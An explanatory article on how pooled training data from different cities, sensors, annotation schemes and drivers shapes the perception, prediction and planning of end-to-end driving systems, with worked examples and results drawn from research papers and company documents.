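# Why driving systems trained on mixed data behave unexpectedly on the road, and why the cause is hard to trace

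## How a driving system learns from pooled recordings

An automated driving system is the combination of sensors, computers and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a vehicle for part or all of a journey. Some systems, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), are Level 2, which means a driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. Others, such as Waymo's robotaxis, operate at Level 4, with nobody at the wheel. In both cases, engineers specify less and less of the car's behavior by hand. Instead, they collect recordings of driving and adjust a neural network, a program with millions or billions of tunable numbers called parameters, until its output resembles the driving in the recordings.

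Developers usually combine recordings from different cities, vehicles and drivers, add simulated drives, and train a single network on all of them. This combined data is the training pool, and any part of it with a common origin (a city, a fleet, a sensor set, a simulator) is a source. Pooling exposes the network to more variety than any one source could provide. It also makes a car's behaviour at a junction in Stuttgart depend to some degree on recordings from Tokyo, through millions of small parameter adjustments that no engineer chose individually. When the car behaves unexpectedly, there may therefore be no line of code that explains why.

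### Perception, prediction and planning

Driving software has three jobs. Perception turns sensor data into a description of the scene, including lanes, signals and a van thirty metres ahead. Prediction estimates where other road users will go over the next few seconds. Planning chooses the car's path, which a controller converts into steering, throttle and braking.

In a modular system, engineers build a separate component for each job, and each component passes its output to the next, first boxes around objects and then their expected tracks. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 270 papers, reports that the planner at the end of the chain is most often a set of programmed rules. Such a system therefore learns only a limited amount from data. The perception component learns from labelled images what a pedestrian looks like, but the rules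 determine whether the car yields. If the car fails to yield, an engineer can check whether the detector missed the person or the rule was wrong. The drawback is that engineers tune each component for a different target. They tune a detector for its average precision over all objects, so missing a parked car in a side street can lower its score as much as missing a child at the kerb.

Chen and colleagues define an end-to-end system as a fully differentiable program that takes in raw sensor data and produces a plan or a control action. "Differentiable" means that it is possible to calculate how a small change in any parameter would alter the final error, so training can adjust every layer at once, from the first, which processes the camera image, to the last, which sets the path. The idea goes back to 1988, when a small network named ALVINN steered using a camera and a laser range finder.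 The stages of such a system exchange features, which are long lists of numbers with no assigned meaning. The system learns every stage from data, including what a pedestrian looks like, whether to yield and how much room to leave.

Many current designs fall between the two. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training from the Perspectives of Data* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes "modular end-to-end" systems, which keep readable outputs for perception and prediction but train all the parts together towards one goal. An engineer can look at the objects such a system detects, but training has also adjusted the detection parameters to suit the planner.

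### One clip, from the car to the road

Suppose a car with recording equipment is driving through Pittsburgh and comes up behind a delivery van stopped in its lane. The driver slows, looks for oncoming traffic, crosses the centre line, passes the van and pulls back in. The manoeuvre takes about ten seconds.

The car records video from its cameras, its own motion, and the returns from its radar or lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) if it has them. The motion matters most for planning because it records what the driver did. Engineers then cut the drive into pieces. In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), a study from New York University and the chip maker NVIDIA, Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues cut sessions lasting 30 seconds to 50 minutes into ten-second clips of 20 frames each.

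Most footage is not used for training. Dimlioglu and colleagues write that collections can run to hundreds of millions of hours of clips, and that training on all of them wastes computing power. Tesla's fleet produces 500 years of driving a day, if the electric-car site EVBase correctly reported a company talk from October 2025. Waymo lists finding the most valuable data among the key challenges of its machine-learning system. Xu and colleagues summarize common practice as a score with three weighted terms: how dangerous the scene was by physical measures, how uncertain the current model is about it, and how much it differs from the existing training data. A clip's score changes as the model does. For example, once the model handles stopped vans well, the uncertainty term falls and the next van clip stays in storage. Each pool therefore depends partly on the model trained on the previous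 pool, and sorting the same footage a year later would yield a different pool.

If the van clip is kept, it needs labels. The planner's label is the path the driver took, so it needs no extra work. For perception and prediction, a person or a network must mark the van, the lane lines and the oncoming cars, and decide whether the van is parked or waiting in traffic, which determines whether the car should overtake or queue. Human annotators do this accurately but slowly. Automatic labelling, in which an existing network labels footage for the new one, can process far more footage, but Xu and colleagues warn of misalignment, noise and labels that drift over time. The new network also learns the existing network's mistakes.

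During training, the network receives the sensor data up to some moment, such as when the driver is about to pull out, and outputs a path for the next few seconds. The training program measures the gap between that path and the one the driver took, then shifts every parameter slightly to narrow the gap. Repeating this over the whole pool is called behaviour cloning, and the learned function from observation to path or control command is called the policy. Some policies output steering and throttle directly, but Chen and colleagues point out that this ties the network to the dynamics of one vehicle. A path transfers more easily to another car but requires a separate controller. This trade-off matters when pooling data from several car models.

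Two further steps often follow. In reinforcement learning, the policy drives in a simulator and receives rewards or penalties for the results. In distillation, engineers train a small "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher" that is too slow for the car. The clip of the Pittsburgh van may influence the student only through the teacher's outputs, so anyone who later tries to connect the car's behaviour with the clip has to trace it through the teacher as well.

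Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a cycle in which an evaluation model named the Critic flags poor driving on the road, engineers generate better alternatives as training data, and the retrained system goes through simulation and a safety review before it reaches the fleet. The fleet's new drives are then used in the next round. Xu and colleagues recommend a version tree that links every saved model to the exact data behind it, so that engineers can trace a gain or loss in performance to the clips they added or removed. It is hard to know from outside how many companies keep one, as Chen and colleagues found little public information on version control and data cleaning in this industry in 2023.

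### What the developers say they train on

The companies' own documents are partly marketing, and they name sources far more readily than proportions. They do show how different the pools are.

Waymo once relied heavily on manual driving. According to its 2025 account, fully autonomous miles now far exceed manual ones, so its system learns increasingly from its own past driving, filtered and corrected by the Critic. Waymo also uses simulation, which Waymo (2026) puts at billions of virtual miles, and a vision-language component trained with Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, whose knowledge comes largely from outside driving. The cars also carry detailed maps. A separate onboard layer checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law and can block it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes this layer as AI-based, with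 techniques from reinforcement learning, so the constraints may be fixed, but some of the software that applies them is learned. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that the growing reliance of Waymo's competitors on single end-to-end systems introduces risks.

Tesla comes closest to the design he had in mind. Its cars use eight cameras, and Tesla's *Article 39*, a document supporting European approval, describes a core neural network that imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans". Tesla attributes safe following distances, anticipation and the handling of traffic signals to "emergent properties" of that learning. It also concedes that choosing a path by continuous probabilistic optimisation fits poorly with deterministic regulation. According to Fortune (2025), Tesla replaced its hand-written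 highway heuristics with an end-to-end network only at the end of September 2024, some months after doing the same for city streets. Much of the protection around the network comes from the supervising driver. A monitoring system can warn the driver in stages and finally stop the car.

Wayve, a London company that supplies carmakers, has perhaps the most mixed pool of the four. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) explains that its own fleets recorded in London, the San Francisco Bay Area, Stuttgart and Tokyo, and that carmakers and other fleets added data, each too little to train a capable model alone. Wayve then drove one model through 90 cities under supervision, without detailed maps or region-specific code. The pool held only sparse partner data for 47% of those cities and no data for 14%. A later company release, reproduced by Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor,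 describes data from over 70 countries and a wide range of vehicle platforms. Pooling clearly helps here. James (2025), in *Wayve's latest data makes the case for generalizable AI driving*, reports that 500 hours of American recordings brought the model close to its British performance, though the figures are Wayve's own.

NVIDIA sells driving software and also publishes models for others to build on. According to its model card, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), one of these models learned from roughly 115,000 hours of multi-camera video and 3.7 million written explanations of driving decisions, with a mixture of automatic and manual labelling. It is a teacher model, which runs in data centres and which carmakers can use to train smaller models. Its training data is private. Outsiders can download a separate dataset of 1,700 hours from 25 countries (NVIDIA, 2026), about 1.5 per cent of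 the private pool's size, so a researcher who studies the public clips is not studying what the model learned from. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA runs an end-to-end system, trained on real and synthetic driving, in parallel with a "classical" safety system.

### The pooled objective

Pools like these can be mixed in at least six respects, often several at once.

| What varies | Example |
|---|---|
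| Drivers | Waymo combines human driving with the driving of its own software. |
| Places | Wayve records in London and Tokyo, where traffic keeps left, and in Stuttgart and the Bay Area, where it keeps right. |
| Sensors | All 306,152 clips in the public dataset of NVIDIA have camera video, but only 160,761 have radar. |
| Labelling rules | One team of annotators draws a single box around a cyclist and the bicycle; another team draws two. |
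| Real and simulated scenes | A developer adds generated crashes, because real ones are scarce. |
| Dates | Some clips show a junction before the city installed traffic lights there, others show it afterwards. |

Behaviour cloning turns all of this into one number to minimise. For a pool of K sources the objective is

L(θ) = Σₖ wₖ · Lₖ(θ), with Lₖ(θ) = (1/nₖ) · Σᵢ ℓ(π_θ(sₖᵢ), aₖᵢ)

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and π_θ for the policy they define. In example i from source k, sₖᵢ is the car's observation and aₖᵢ is the driver's action. The loss ℓ measures the distance between the policy's output and the driver's action, such as the average gap in metres between two paths. Lₖ is the average of that loss over the nₖ examples of source k. The mixture weight wₖ sets how much source k counts, and the K weights add up to one. Drawing clips at random from the whole pool also sets these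 weights, making each one proportional to the size of its source.

Training with this formula improves the average fit. Suppose source A carries 95% of the weight and source B 5%, and a parameter change cuts the average error on A by one centimetre but raises it on B by fifteen. The total still falls by 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 15 = 0.2 centimetres, so training will make the change. The same arithmetic applies where drivers in the pool disagree, some passing the van and others waiting behind it.

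Changing the weights given to different data changes these trade-offs. *Scaling-Aware Data Selection* gives the example of clips from curving roads, which might improve lane keeping but make the ride less comfortable. In a test with a fixed budget of synthetic data and identical training, *Closed Loop Dynamic Driving Data Mixture for Real-Synthetic Co-Training* (2026) reports an overall driving score of 85.6 with its own weighting method, up from 84.9 with uniform weights. The component for staying on the drivable surface rose from 96.2 to 96.8, while the one for making progress fell from 87.6 to 87.4. Differences this small may partly be noise between training runs.

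The formula contains no traffic rules. Red lights influence the system only because the recorded drivers stopped at them, and if some drivers rolled through stop signs, training treats that as correct too. The formula also has no term for collisions. Under a plain distance loss, a plan that runs thirty centimetres to the right of the driver's path gets the same penalty whether that space is empty or occupied by a cyclist.

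Many developers add what is missing. The planner that Dimlioglu and colleagues used can also learn from scores for rule compliance, although they turned this off in their larger experiment because the scores took too long to compute. Reinforcement learning adds rewards for progress and penalties for crashes, but Chen and colleagues caution that simple rewards can encourage risky driving.

### What counts as unexpected

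Behaviour is unexpected when the developers neither specified nor predicted it, whether or not it is safe. Tesla asks European regulators to let its system exceed the detected speed limit when the surrounding traffic does, and supports the request with 708 randomly selected samples of the system doing so. Tesla predicted this behaviour, so it is not unexpected, even if one considers it unsafe. A car that starts leaving extra room at certain crossings after an update, for no reason its engineers can name, is behaving unexpectedly but probably harming nobody. Behaviour can also stop being unexpected once developers know about it. Tesla never wrote the "emergent properties" it advertises into the software, but it could count on them after tests had revealed them.

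Good safety statistics do not show what the car will do behind one particular van either. Tesla reports rates of major collisions 40 to 69% lower than for its manually driven cars with active safety features, but warns in the same document that the comparison does not control for weather, traffic density or time of day. Even taken at face value, these rates are averages over nearly two billion miles in 2025.

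A common cause of unexpected behaviour is distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training pool and those the car encounters on the road. For example, a policy that learned to handle stopped vans on wide American streets may encounter one in a narrow lane in Yokohama, where there is no room for the manoeuvre it learned.

Whether engineers notice such a problem before release depends partly on how they test the system. An open-loop test compares the planned path with the recorded one, and the plan never moves the car. In a closed-loop test, on a road or in a simulator, the system's actions change its next sensor inputs, so small errors can grow. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* notes that most training recipes are open-loop, while all real driving is closed-loop.

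## Perception data from different sensors, places and labelling rules

A detector is the part of a perception system that finds objects in an image or lidar scan. It draws a box around each object and gives it a class name and a confidence between 0 and 1. It learns from boxes that human annotators drew, and each dataset has its own labelling rules. These rules often conflict, so a developer who merges datasets often ends up with inconsistent labels. Carmakers keep their own datasets private, so most of the evidence comes from public ones, such as KITTI (recorded around Karlsruhe), nuScenes (Boston and Singapore) and Waymo's (Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco).

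### One cyclist, several correct answers

*Bridging Annotation Gaps* (Kennerley, Schönlieb and colleagues, 2025) compares the boxes in three road datasets. In Cityscapes, a set of German street scenes, annotators drew one box around the rider and another around the bicycle. Waymo's data and nuImages, a companion to nuScenes, use a single box for both, but the two datasets give the class different names. Renaming classes cannot remove all such differences. For example, the nuImages class "police vehicle" includes both cars and motorcycles, which Cityscapes labels separately. Descriptions of the rules also disagree. *UniFlow* (2025), a study of lidar data, states that bicycle boxes in nuScenes leave out the rider, which is hard to reconcile with the single box in nuImages.

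Annotators also miss objects. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) re-annotated several well-known datasets, which reduced the share of missing objects by 50% in Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, and by 72% in KITTI. Missing boxes do harm because training normally treats every region without a box as background, so a detector's loss goes up when it correctly finds an unlabelled cyclist.

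Suppose a pool contains 1,000 distant cyclists who look much alike. Source A has 500 of them, and its annotators box each as "cyclist". Source B has 200, boxed as "rider" plus "bicycle". Source C has 300, and its annotators skip anything that far away. To simplify, treat each cyclist as one image region that needs one class. The average loss over these regions is

−(0.5 · log p(cyclist) + 0.2 · log p(rider) + 0.3 · log p)

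and the probabilities that minimise it are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the shares of the labels themselves. A detector that learned from source A alone would give "cyclist" a confidence near 1. If the driving software discards boxes below 0.6, the pooled detector reports no cyclist, although all 1,000 regions contained one. Longer training would not help, because 0.5 is already the best fit to these labels. And if the developer doubles source C to 600 cyclists, the confidence drops to 500/1,300, or 0.38, without anyone having touched the labels in source A.

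A large network can partly avoid the conflict by learning to recognise the source. Each fleet's images have their own colours and viewing angle, so the network can learn to box distant cyclists in images that resemble source A's and ignore them in images that resemble source C's. It would then score well in tests on both sources. On a new car, whether it boxed distant cyclists would depend on which fleet's images the new car's images resembled.

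### Making the labels agree

The obvious remedy is a common label scheme. Lambert, Liu and colleagues (2021) built one in *MSeg* for semantic segmentation, the task of giving every pixel a class. They combined seven datasets, four of them from driving. A plain merge produced 316 classes, which they reduced to 194 by merging some and splitting others. Classes can be merged with a few lines of code, but to split them, someone has to look at every "person" in one dataset and decide whether another dataset would call it a pedestrian, a bicyclist or a motorcyclist. Crowd workers reclassified 221,323 object outlines this way, which took more than 1.34 years of labour.

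Lambert and colleagues then trained the same network on three versions of the pool and tested it on six datasets not used in training. The score is the area where predicted and true regions overlap, as a percentage of the total area they cover, averaged over classes.

| Test data | Plain merge | Common classes | Common classes, relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CamVid (driving, UK) | 56.3 | 82.0 | 83.3 |
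| WildDash (driving, worldwide) | 55.9 | 62.7 | 62.0 |
| KITTI (driving, Germany) | 61.6 | 65.5 | 67.0 |
| All six, harmonic mean | 33.1 | 57.6 | 59.2 |

The harmonic mean in the bottom row exaggerates the benefit for driving because it depends heavily on the worst scores. The plain merge did worst on everyday photographs, partly because the test counted its classes only where the names matched exactly. On the driving sets, the common classes raised scores by 4 to 26 points. The expensive relabelling added just over a point on two of those sets and lowered the score on the third by 0.7.

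A common labelling scheme also loses detail. MSeg merged one source dataset's separate classes for potholes, bike lanes and crosswalks into "road". *DrivIng* (2026), a German dataset, put e-scooters and cyclists in the nuScenes class "bicycle" to fit existing software, and left animals out of the detection task because there were too few. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), a driving model trained on nuScenes and the much larger OpenScene, adopted OpenScene's classes. As a result, the model learns what construction-zone signs look like only from OpenScene, and its ability to recognise them depends on that dataset's cameras and cities.

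Another approach keeps the labels unchanged and limits which outputs each dataset trains. *Geometry-Grounded Unified 3D Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a shared network with separate output branches, called heads, for tasks such as detecting objects and estimating depth. Each of five datasets trains only the heads for which it has annotations. Joint training gave better detection results than training on single datasets. This approach can handle a dataset with no bounding boxes, but it doesn't correct for incomplete ones, as when a dataset has boxes for nearby cyclists but not distant ones.

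Kennerley and colleagues instead translate labels into the rules of whichever dataset matters most. They train one detector per dataset, use each detector to label the other datasets' images by its own dataset's rules, and train a further network to combine these predictions with the human labels. Average precision (a score that rewards finding real objects and penalises false detections) rose from 55.2 to 59.6 on Cityscapes and from 44.6 to 47.9 on Waymo. The baseline detector was trained on the target dataset alone, so the gains combine the effects of more images and better labels. In a second experiment with translated labels, the score rose from 45.0 to 53.4 on ACDC, a small collection of bad-weather scenes, but fell from 57.2 to 56.1 on BDD100K, which has almost 70,000 images. Doubling the training time raised the BDD100K score to 57.6, but Kennerley and colleagues list no equally long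 run without the extra data.

### Cameras, lidar and the size of cars

Even with perfect labels, differences between sensors would remain. A camera detector must estimate distance from a flat image, and it relies on regularities that hold for only one camera. An object's height in pixels is h = f · H / Z, where f is the focal length in pixels, H the real height and Z the distance. A car 1.5 metres tall and 30 metres away is 50 pixels high at a focal length of 1,000 and 100 pixels high at 2,000. A network trained only on images from the first camera would place the car in the second image at 15 metres. Mounting height also affects the estimate. If engineers raise a level camera from 1.5 to 2 metres above the road, a car whose tyres touch the ground at the image row that used to correspond to 20 metres is now about 27 metres away.

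Kuang, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured the combined effect in *CoIn3D*. A camera detector trained on nuScenes reached an average precision of 0.04 on Waymo's images, while the same design trained on Waymo reached 0.55. To correct for sensor differences, they divided the network's internal features by the square of the focal length, gave the network the expected distance to the road surface at each pixel, and rendered the training scenes from random camera positions. This raised the score to 0.38, and once the random rendering was in place, most of the gain came from the focal-length step.

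The same correction seems to determine whether pooling helps. *Towards Intrinsic-Aware Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2026) reports on a detector that accounts for focal length. The detector's score on KITTI rose from 24.4 to 26.5 when nuScenes was added to the training data, and to 28.9 when Waymo's data was added as well. A comparison detector in the same study fell from 23.6 to 17.3 on KITTI when trained on pooled data. A loss on one source caused by training on another is called negative transfer.

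Lidar scanners differ mainly in point density. According to *Perspective-Invariant 3D Object Detection* (2025), a nuScenes scene contains about 25,000 points from 32 laser beams, and a KITTI scene about 118,000 from 64. A distant pedestrian who forms a recognisable shape in KITTI may be only a handful of points in nuScenes. *AutoExpert* (2025) attributes a detector's severe drop in performance to such differences when it moved from Argoverse 2, an American dataset, to nuScenes.

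*Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (2025) reports that detectors trained on several lidar datasets do worse than detectors trained on each one separately. Differences between the scanners may not be the main reason. UniFlow's developers pooled lidar datasets for a task that needs no class names, estimating how each point moves between scans, and improved on their baselines by 35.2% on nuScenes and 5.1% on Waymo. They suggest that ambiguous labels could explain why pooling helps motion estimation but harms detection. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the two tasks also differ in other ways.

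The objects themselves also vary from place to place. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained lidar detectors on each of five datasets and tested them on the other four. On nearby, unobstructed cars in Waymo's American data, a detector trained on KITTI, which was recorded in Germany, scored 11.9, against 85.3 for one trained on Waymo. The KITTI detector found the cars but drew boxes of the wrong size. A box counted as correct only if it overlapped the true one by at least 70%. With a 40% threshold, in tests on KITTI, detectors trained on foreign data did about as well as the local one. Germany's best-selling car at the time was a Volkswagen Golf, about four metres long, and America's was a Ford pickup of about five. Lidar measures only the near side of a car, so a detector has to estimate the rest from the cars in its training data.

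Adding the average size difference to the finished boxes barely helped, raising the score to 16.2, because the detector had already stretched its boxes a little for the larger cars and the correction overshot. Resizing the cars in the German training data and continuing the training gave a score of 53.3, and using ten labelled scenes from Waymo gave 70.9. Wang and colleagues moved detectors between countries rather than pooling data, but the problem remains when data are pooled. If a four-metre and a five-metre car look the same from behind and appear equally often, the guess with the smallest squared error is 4.5 metres, which is wrong for both.

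### Predicting what other road users will do

Prediction models work from tracks, the recorded positions of road users over time, so camera and lidar differences affect them less directly. Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024), in *UniTraj*, pooled three motion datasets after converting them to a common format. The conversion kept only what all three could supply, so the models lost the vehicle dimensions that Waymo records. Each model proposes six paths for a vehicle over the next six seconds. The error is the distance in metres from the vehicle's true end point to the nearest proposal, plus a penalty if the model gave that proposal a low probability. For MTR, the largest model in the study, the errors were:

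| Training data | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 2.86 | 2.08 | 2.13 |
| Waymo only | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| All three | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 |

Pooling improved results most on the smallest dataset and not at all on Waymo, which supplied about 89% of the examples. AutoBot, which has one-fortieth of MTR's parameters, became very slightly worse on Argoverse 2. Feng and colleagues suspect it was too small to use the additional data.

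Within nuScenes, training on the pool helped most with turns and U-turns, which are scarce there. MTR's error on right-hand U-turns fell from 8.13 to 2.98 because the pool held many more examples of them. Its error on driving straight, by far the most common manoeuvre, fell only from 2.58 to 2.31. The error hardly changed for the tracks that were hardest to extrapolate, from 4.25 to 4.20, and rose slightly for stationary vehicles, from 2.15 to 2.23. Geography mattered even within a single dataset with uniform annotation. When AutoBot was trained only on data from Singapore, where traffic keeps left, its error was 2.1 there and 4.9 in Pittsburgh.

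All three datasets record mostly orderly, lane-based traffic. For *HetroD*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) used drones to film six busy sites in Taiwan and extracted 65,400 tracks, about 70% of them from pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Scooters outnumber cars there, and riders weave between lanes, filter through queues and negotiate right of way informally. The researchers ran these scenes and scenes from the standard datasets through a prediction model trained on Waymo, then plotted the model's internal representations in two dimensions. Scenes from Waymo and nuScenes largely overlapped, while the Taiwanese scenes lay in separate regions.

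The error of MTR trained on Waymo accordingly rose from 2.28 on Waymo's scenes to 6.71 in Taiwan. Two-wheelers were the hardest to predict, with an error of 8.69 compared with 3.64 for cars and other vehicles. Some of this gap comes from the camera's viewpoint rather than the traffic, because a drone sees every road user without interruption, while a car loses sight of them behind other vehicles. A model trained on drone footage from China had an error of only 3.30 in Taiwan, and Chen, Chang and colleagues consider viewpoint a large part of the shift. They also ran two rule-based planners, which do not learn from pooled data, through the recorded scenes. The better one caused collisions in 4.0% of the Taiwanese scenarios, up from 0.6% on a standard benchmark, and contacts with pedestrians and two-wheelers came from the side far more often than from the front. Real riders might have avoided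 some of these collisions by swerving, which the simulated riders could not do. Even so, dense mixed traffic is evidently difficult in itself as well as unfamiliar.

### From a wrong box to the brakes

Detection benchmarks score boxes, not braking, so the effect of a late detection on braking has to be calculated. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) towards a cyclist who has stopped in its lane. To stop within a distance d from a speed v, it needs a steady deceleration of v²/2d. If the software accepts the cyclist at 60 metres, that is 1.6 m/s², which passengers would barely notice. At 25 metres it is 3.9 m/s², which passengers would feel and a following driver might not expect. The conflicting labels in the earlier example would cause this kind of delay, because the detector's confidence would pass the threshold only once the cyclist looked enough like the nearby cyclists that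 annotators in every source had boxed.

A vehicle can brake needlessly because its detector reports an object that does not exist. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) shows cases from KITTI in which a detector put a pedestrian box on empty background. A detector can also cause needless braking by putting a real object in the wrong place. A car 1.9 metres wide, centred in a lane 3.5 metres wide, has 0.8 metres to spare on each side. If the detector shifts the car sideways by a metre, it appears to intrude into the next lane, and a vehicle travelling there may brake for it. Prediction errors can have the same effect. In crowded Taiwanese scenes, the model trained on Waymo tended to project movements too far, so a scooter about to stop at the edge of the lane could look as if it were about to cross.

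An end-to-end system has no single threshold of this kind, and its planner can make up for some labelling errors because the recorded drivers slowed for cyclists whether or not an annotator had boxed them (though drivers also differ from one another). Where a threshold exists, engineers can lower it to detect cyclists sooner, but the car may then brake for shadows too. Suppose shadows on a wall typically score 0.55. With source A's labels alone, cyclists score close to 1, so a threshold of 0.6 separates them from shadows. After pooling, distant cyclists score 0.5, which is lower than the shadows, so no threshold can detect them and exclude shadows. At 0.6 the car brakes late for cyclists, and at 0.45 it brakes for shadows as well. An engineer who replays a stop for a shadow will see that the shadow scored above the threshold, but nothing in the recording shows that the problem began with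 source C, whose annotators skipped distant cyclists in another city.

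## Learning from drivers who behave differently

Two drivers can respond to the same scene in opposite ways and both drive well. This makes recorded driving harder to reconcile than labeled images, where a shared rulebook could, at least in principle, settle how to draw a box around a cyclist. An American driver may turn right at a red light after checking for traffic, while a driver in Singapore generally has to wait. One driver overtakes a stopped van immediately, while another hangs back after noticing a cyclist the cameras missed. The recordings rarely show why each driver acted as they did.

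### The reason the recording leaves out

Call the reason behind an action its context, c. It may be the local traffic law, a custom, the driver's temperament, or a turn the driver is about to make. Write o for what the car observes and a for the driver's action. The probability that a driver in the pool takes action a after observing o is then

p(a|o) = Σ_c p(c|o) · p(a|o,c)

The term p(a|o,c) describes how drivers in context c act when they see observation o, and p(c|o) is how often observation o comes from context c in the training data. Behaviour cloning fits p(a|o). Because the network never receives c, it learns a mixture of the drivers' behaviour, weighted by p(c|o). Doubling the recordings from one city can therefore change how the car drives in another, wherever the two cities look alike. If the observation identifies the context, p(c|o) is close to 1 for that context and the problem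 disappears.

Suppose a lorry is parked in the road. In the pool, 60% of drivers pass 1.5 metres to the left of its centre and 40% pass 1.5 metres to the right. To keep the numbers simple, treat the car as a point and the lorry as 2.5 metres wide, so that both paths clear it. A policy that outputs one path and learns from squared error will choose the sideways offset x (negative to the left) that minimises

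0.6 · (x + 1.5)² + 0.4 · (x − 1.5)²

The derivative is 2(x + 0.3), which is zero at x = −0.3. This path runs 0.3 metres left of centre, into the lorry, where nobody in the pool drove. Its loss is 2.16, compared with 3.60 for the safe path on the left, so training would move a policy away from that safe path and towards the crash. With real vehicle widths the drivers would swing out further, but the average path would still be only a fifth as far from centre as theirs.

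Many planners learn by minimising absolute error instead, which favours the median over the mean. In this example the median is the left-hand path, so the car gets past. But suppose 40% of drivers pass on the left, 40% pass on the right and 20% wait behind the lorry. The loss treats the sideways and forward coordinates separately. The median sideways offset is zero, and the median forward position is beyond the lorry because 80% of drivers pass it. Together, these medians give a path straight through the lorry.

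### Choosing one habit

A planner can avoid such averages by scoring a list of candidate paths. *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Noguchi and Yamamoto, 2025), a paper from Toyota, uses 4,096 paths clustered from recorded driving. At the lorry, such a planner would learn to give the left-hand path a probability of 0.6, the right-hand path 0.4 and the middle path zero, so the car would miss the lorry whichever path the planner sampled.

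The system may still follow a habit from the wrong country. Suppose all the drivers who passed on the left were in countries where traffic keeps right, and all those who passed on the right were in countries where it keeps left. If nothing in view indicates the country, a car in Britain will pass on the kerb side six times in ten. If it always takes the most probable path, it will pass on the kerb side every time.

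A clue helps only as far as it is reliable. If a certain road marking is four times as common where traffic keeps left, seeing it raises the probability of left-hand traffic from 0.4 to (0.4 × 4) / (0.4 × 4 + 0.6), or 0.73. The car that samples its path now errs 27% of the time, while the car that takes the most probable path doesn't err until it reaches a street without the marking. A car that samples a new path each time it replans may also switch paths on the way to the lorry. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, two successive draws differ 48% of the time.

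Even a network that recognises the country may not have learned how drivers behave there. *GEODRIVE-BENCH* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) tests vision-language models on 5,053 multiple-choice questions about road scenes in six countries, without naming the country. These models take images and text as input and respond in text, and some developers now build them into driving systems. One of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answered 97.0% of the perception questions correctly for the United States and 16.4% for Japan. When the researchers added the relevant traffic rule to the question, its score on Japan rose to 82.4%. The model had apparently detected the sign or signal but not learned its local meaning. Japan's stop sign, for instance, is an inverted triangle, a shape that means "give way" in many other countries.

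Ma and colleagues also classified about 500 errors by hand. They attributed 84% of the sampled Japanese errors from a second model, InternVL3-8B, to missing knowledge of the rule. When asked about school-warning signs, this model identified India from auto-rickshaws and China from number plates, but still chose a generic yellow diamond. In terms of the formula, it had a good estimate of p(c|o) but a poor one of p(a|o,c).

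These results come from exam questions, and a model that answers them wrongly might still brake at the right moment. Some of the questions can also be guessed without the image. Qwen3-VL-8B got 59% right with the image and 47% without it, and Ma and colleagues suspect that cautious options such as slowing down are often correct whatever the scene. But the gap between countries is too large for guessing to explain, and it appeared in every open model they tested.

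### When a larger pool drives worse

Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HEAT*, examine whether mixing data from different places harms the driving itself. They trained camera-based planners on three datasets together: nuScenes, a tenth of Waymo's end-to-end dataset, and NAVSIM, a benchmark built from the nuPlan recordings. NAVSIM scores a plan out of 100 based on avoiding collisions, staying on the road, keeping a safety margin, comfort and progress.

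| Planner | NAVSIM score, trained on NAVSIM only | NAVSIM score, trained on all three |
|---|---|---|
| LTF | 83.8 | 55.6 |
| BEVPlanner++ | 79.0 | 69.6 |
| LAW | 84.6 | 72.3 |
| HEAT without its additions | 83.2 | 71.4 |
| HEAT | – | 85.2 |

Every existing planner showed negative transfer. LTF lost most on progress, where its score fell from 79.0 to 36.4. Pooling the data also helped, because a planner trained only on NAVSIM was almost useless elsewhere. On Waymo's data, HEAT without its additions was an average of 6.43 metres from the recorded path when trained only on NAVSIM, and 2.48 metres when trained on the pooled data.

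HEAT's additions recover the loss by sorting clips by what the driver did. Cho and colleagues grouped the recorded paths into 18 clusters and trained the network to give clips in the same cluster similar internal features, regardless of city or camera. They also stored typical features for each cluster, which the planner uses to choose a path. Without these steps, the network's features clustered by dataset. The NAVSIM score was 72.3 with a single cluster and 78.8 with three, which roughly separated going straight, turning left and turning right.

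Much of the drop seems to have come from how the scenes looked rather than from differences in driving culture. nuScenes and nuPlan were both recorded partly in Boston and Singapore, so they share laws and customs. But their cameras differ. nuScenes has six views where the others have eight, so the researchers filled the gap with two blank images. HEAT also recovered its score without any information about local rules. In the lorry example, HEAT would put the drivers who passed on the left and those who passed on the right into different clusters, but it would still have to choose between them.

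*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) tests transfer from Singapore to Boston without cameras, giving the policy the positions of roads and vehicles directly. The policy learned by imitating the driving in 3,200 nine-second scenes from Singapore, where traffic keeps left, and then controlled the moving vehicles in simulated Boston scenes. It failed to reach its goal 63.3% of the time. In one scene, a car kept to the left and hit an oncoming car head-on after 3.6 seconds. By the end of the scene, three of the four cars had collided and none had reached its goal.

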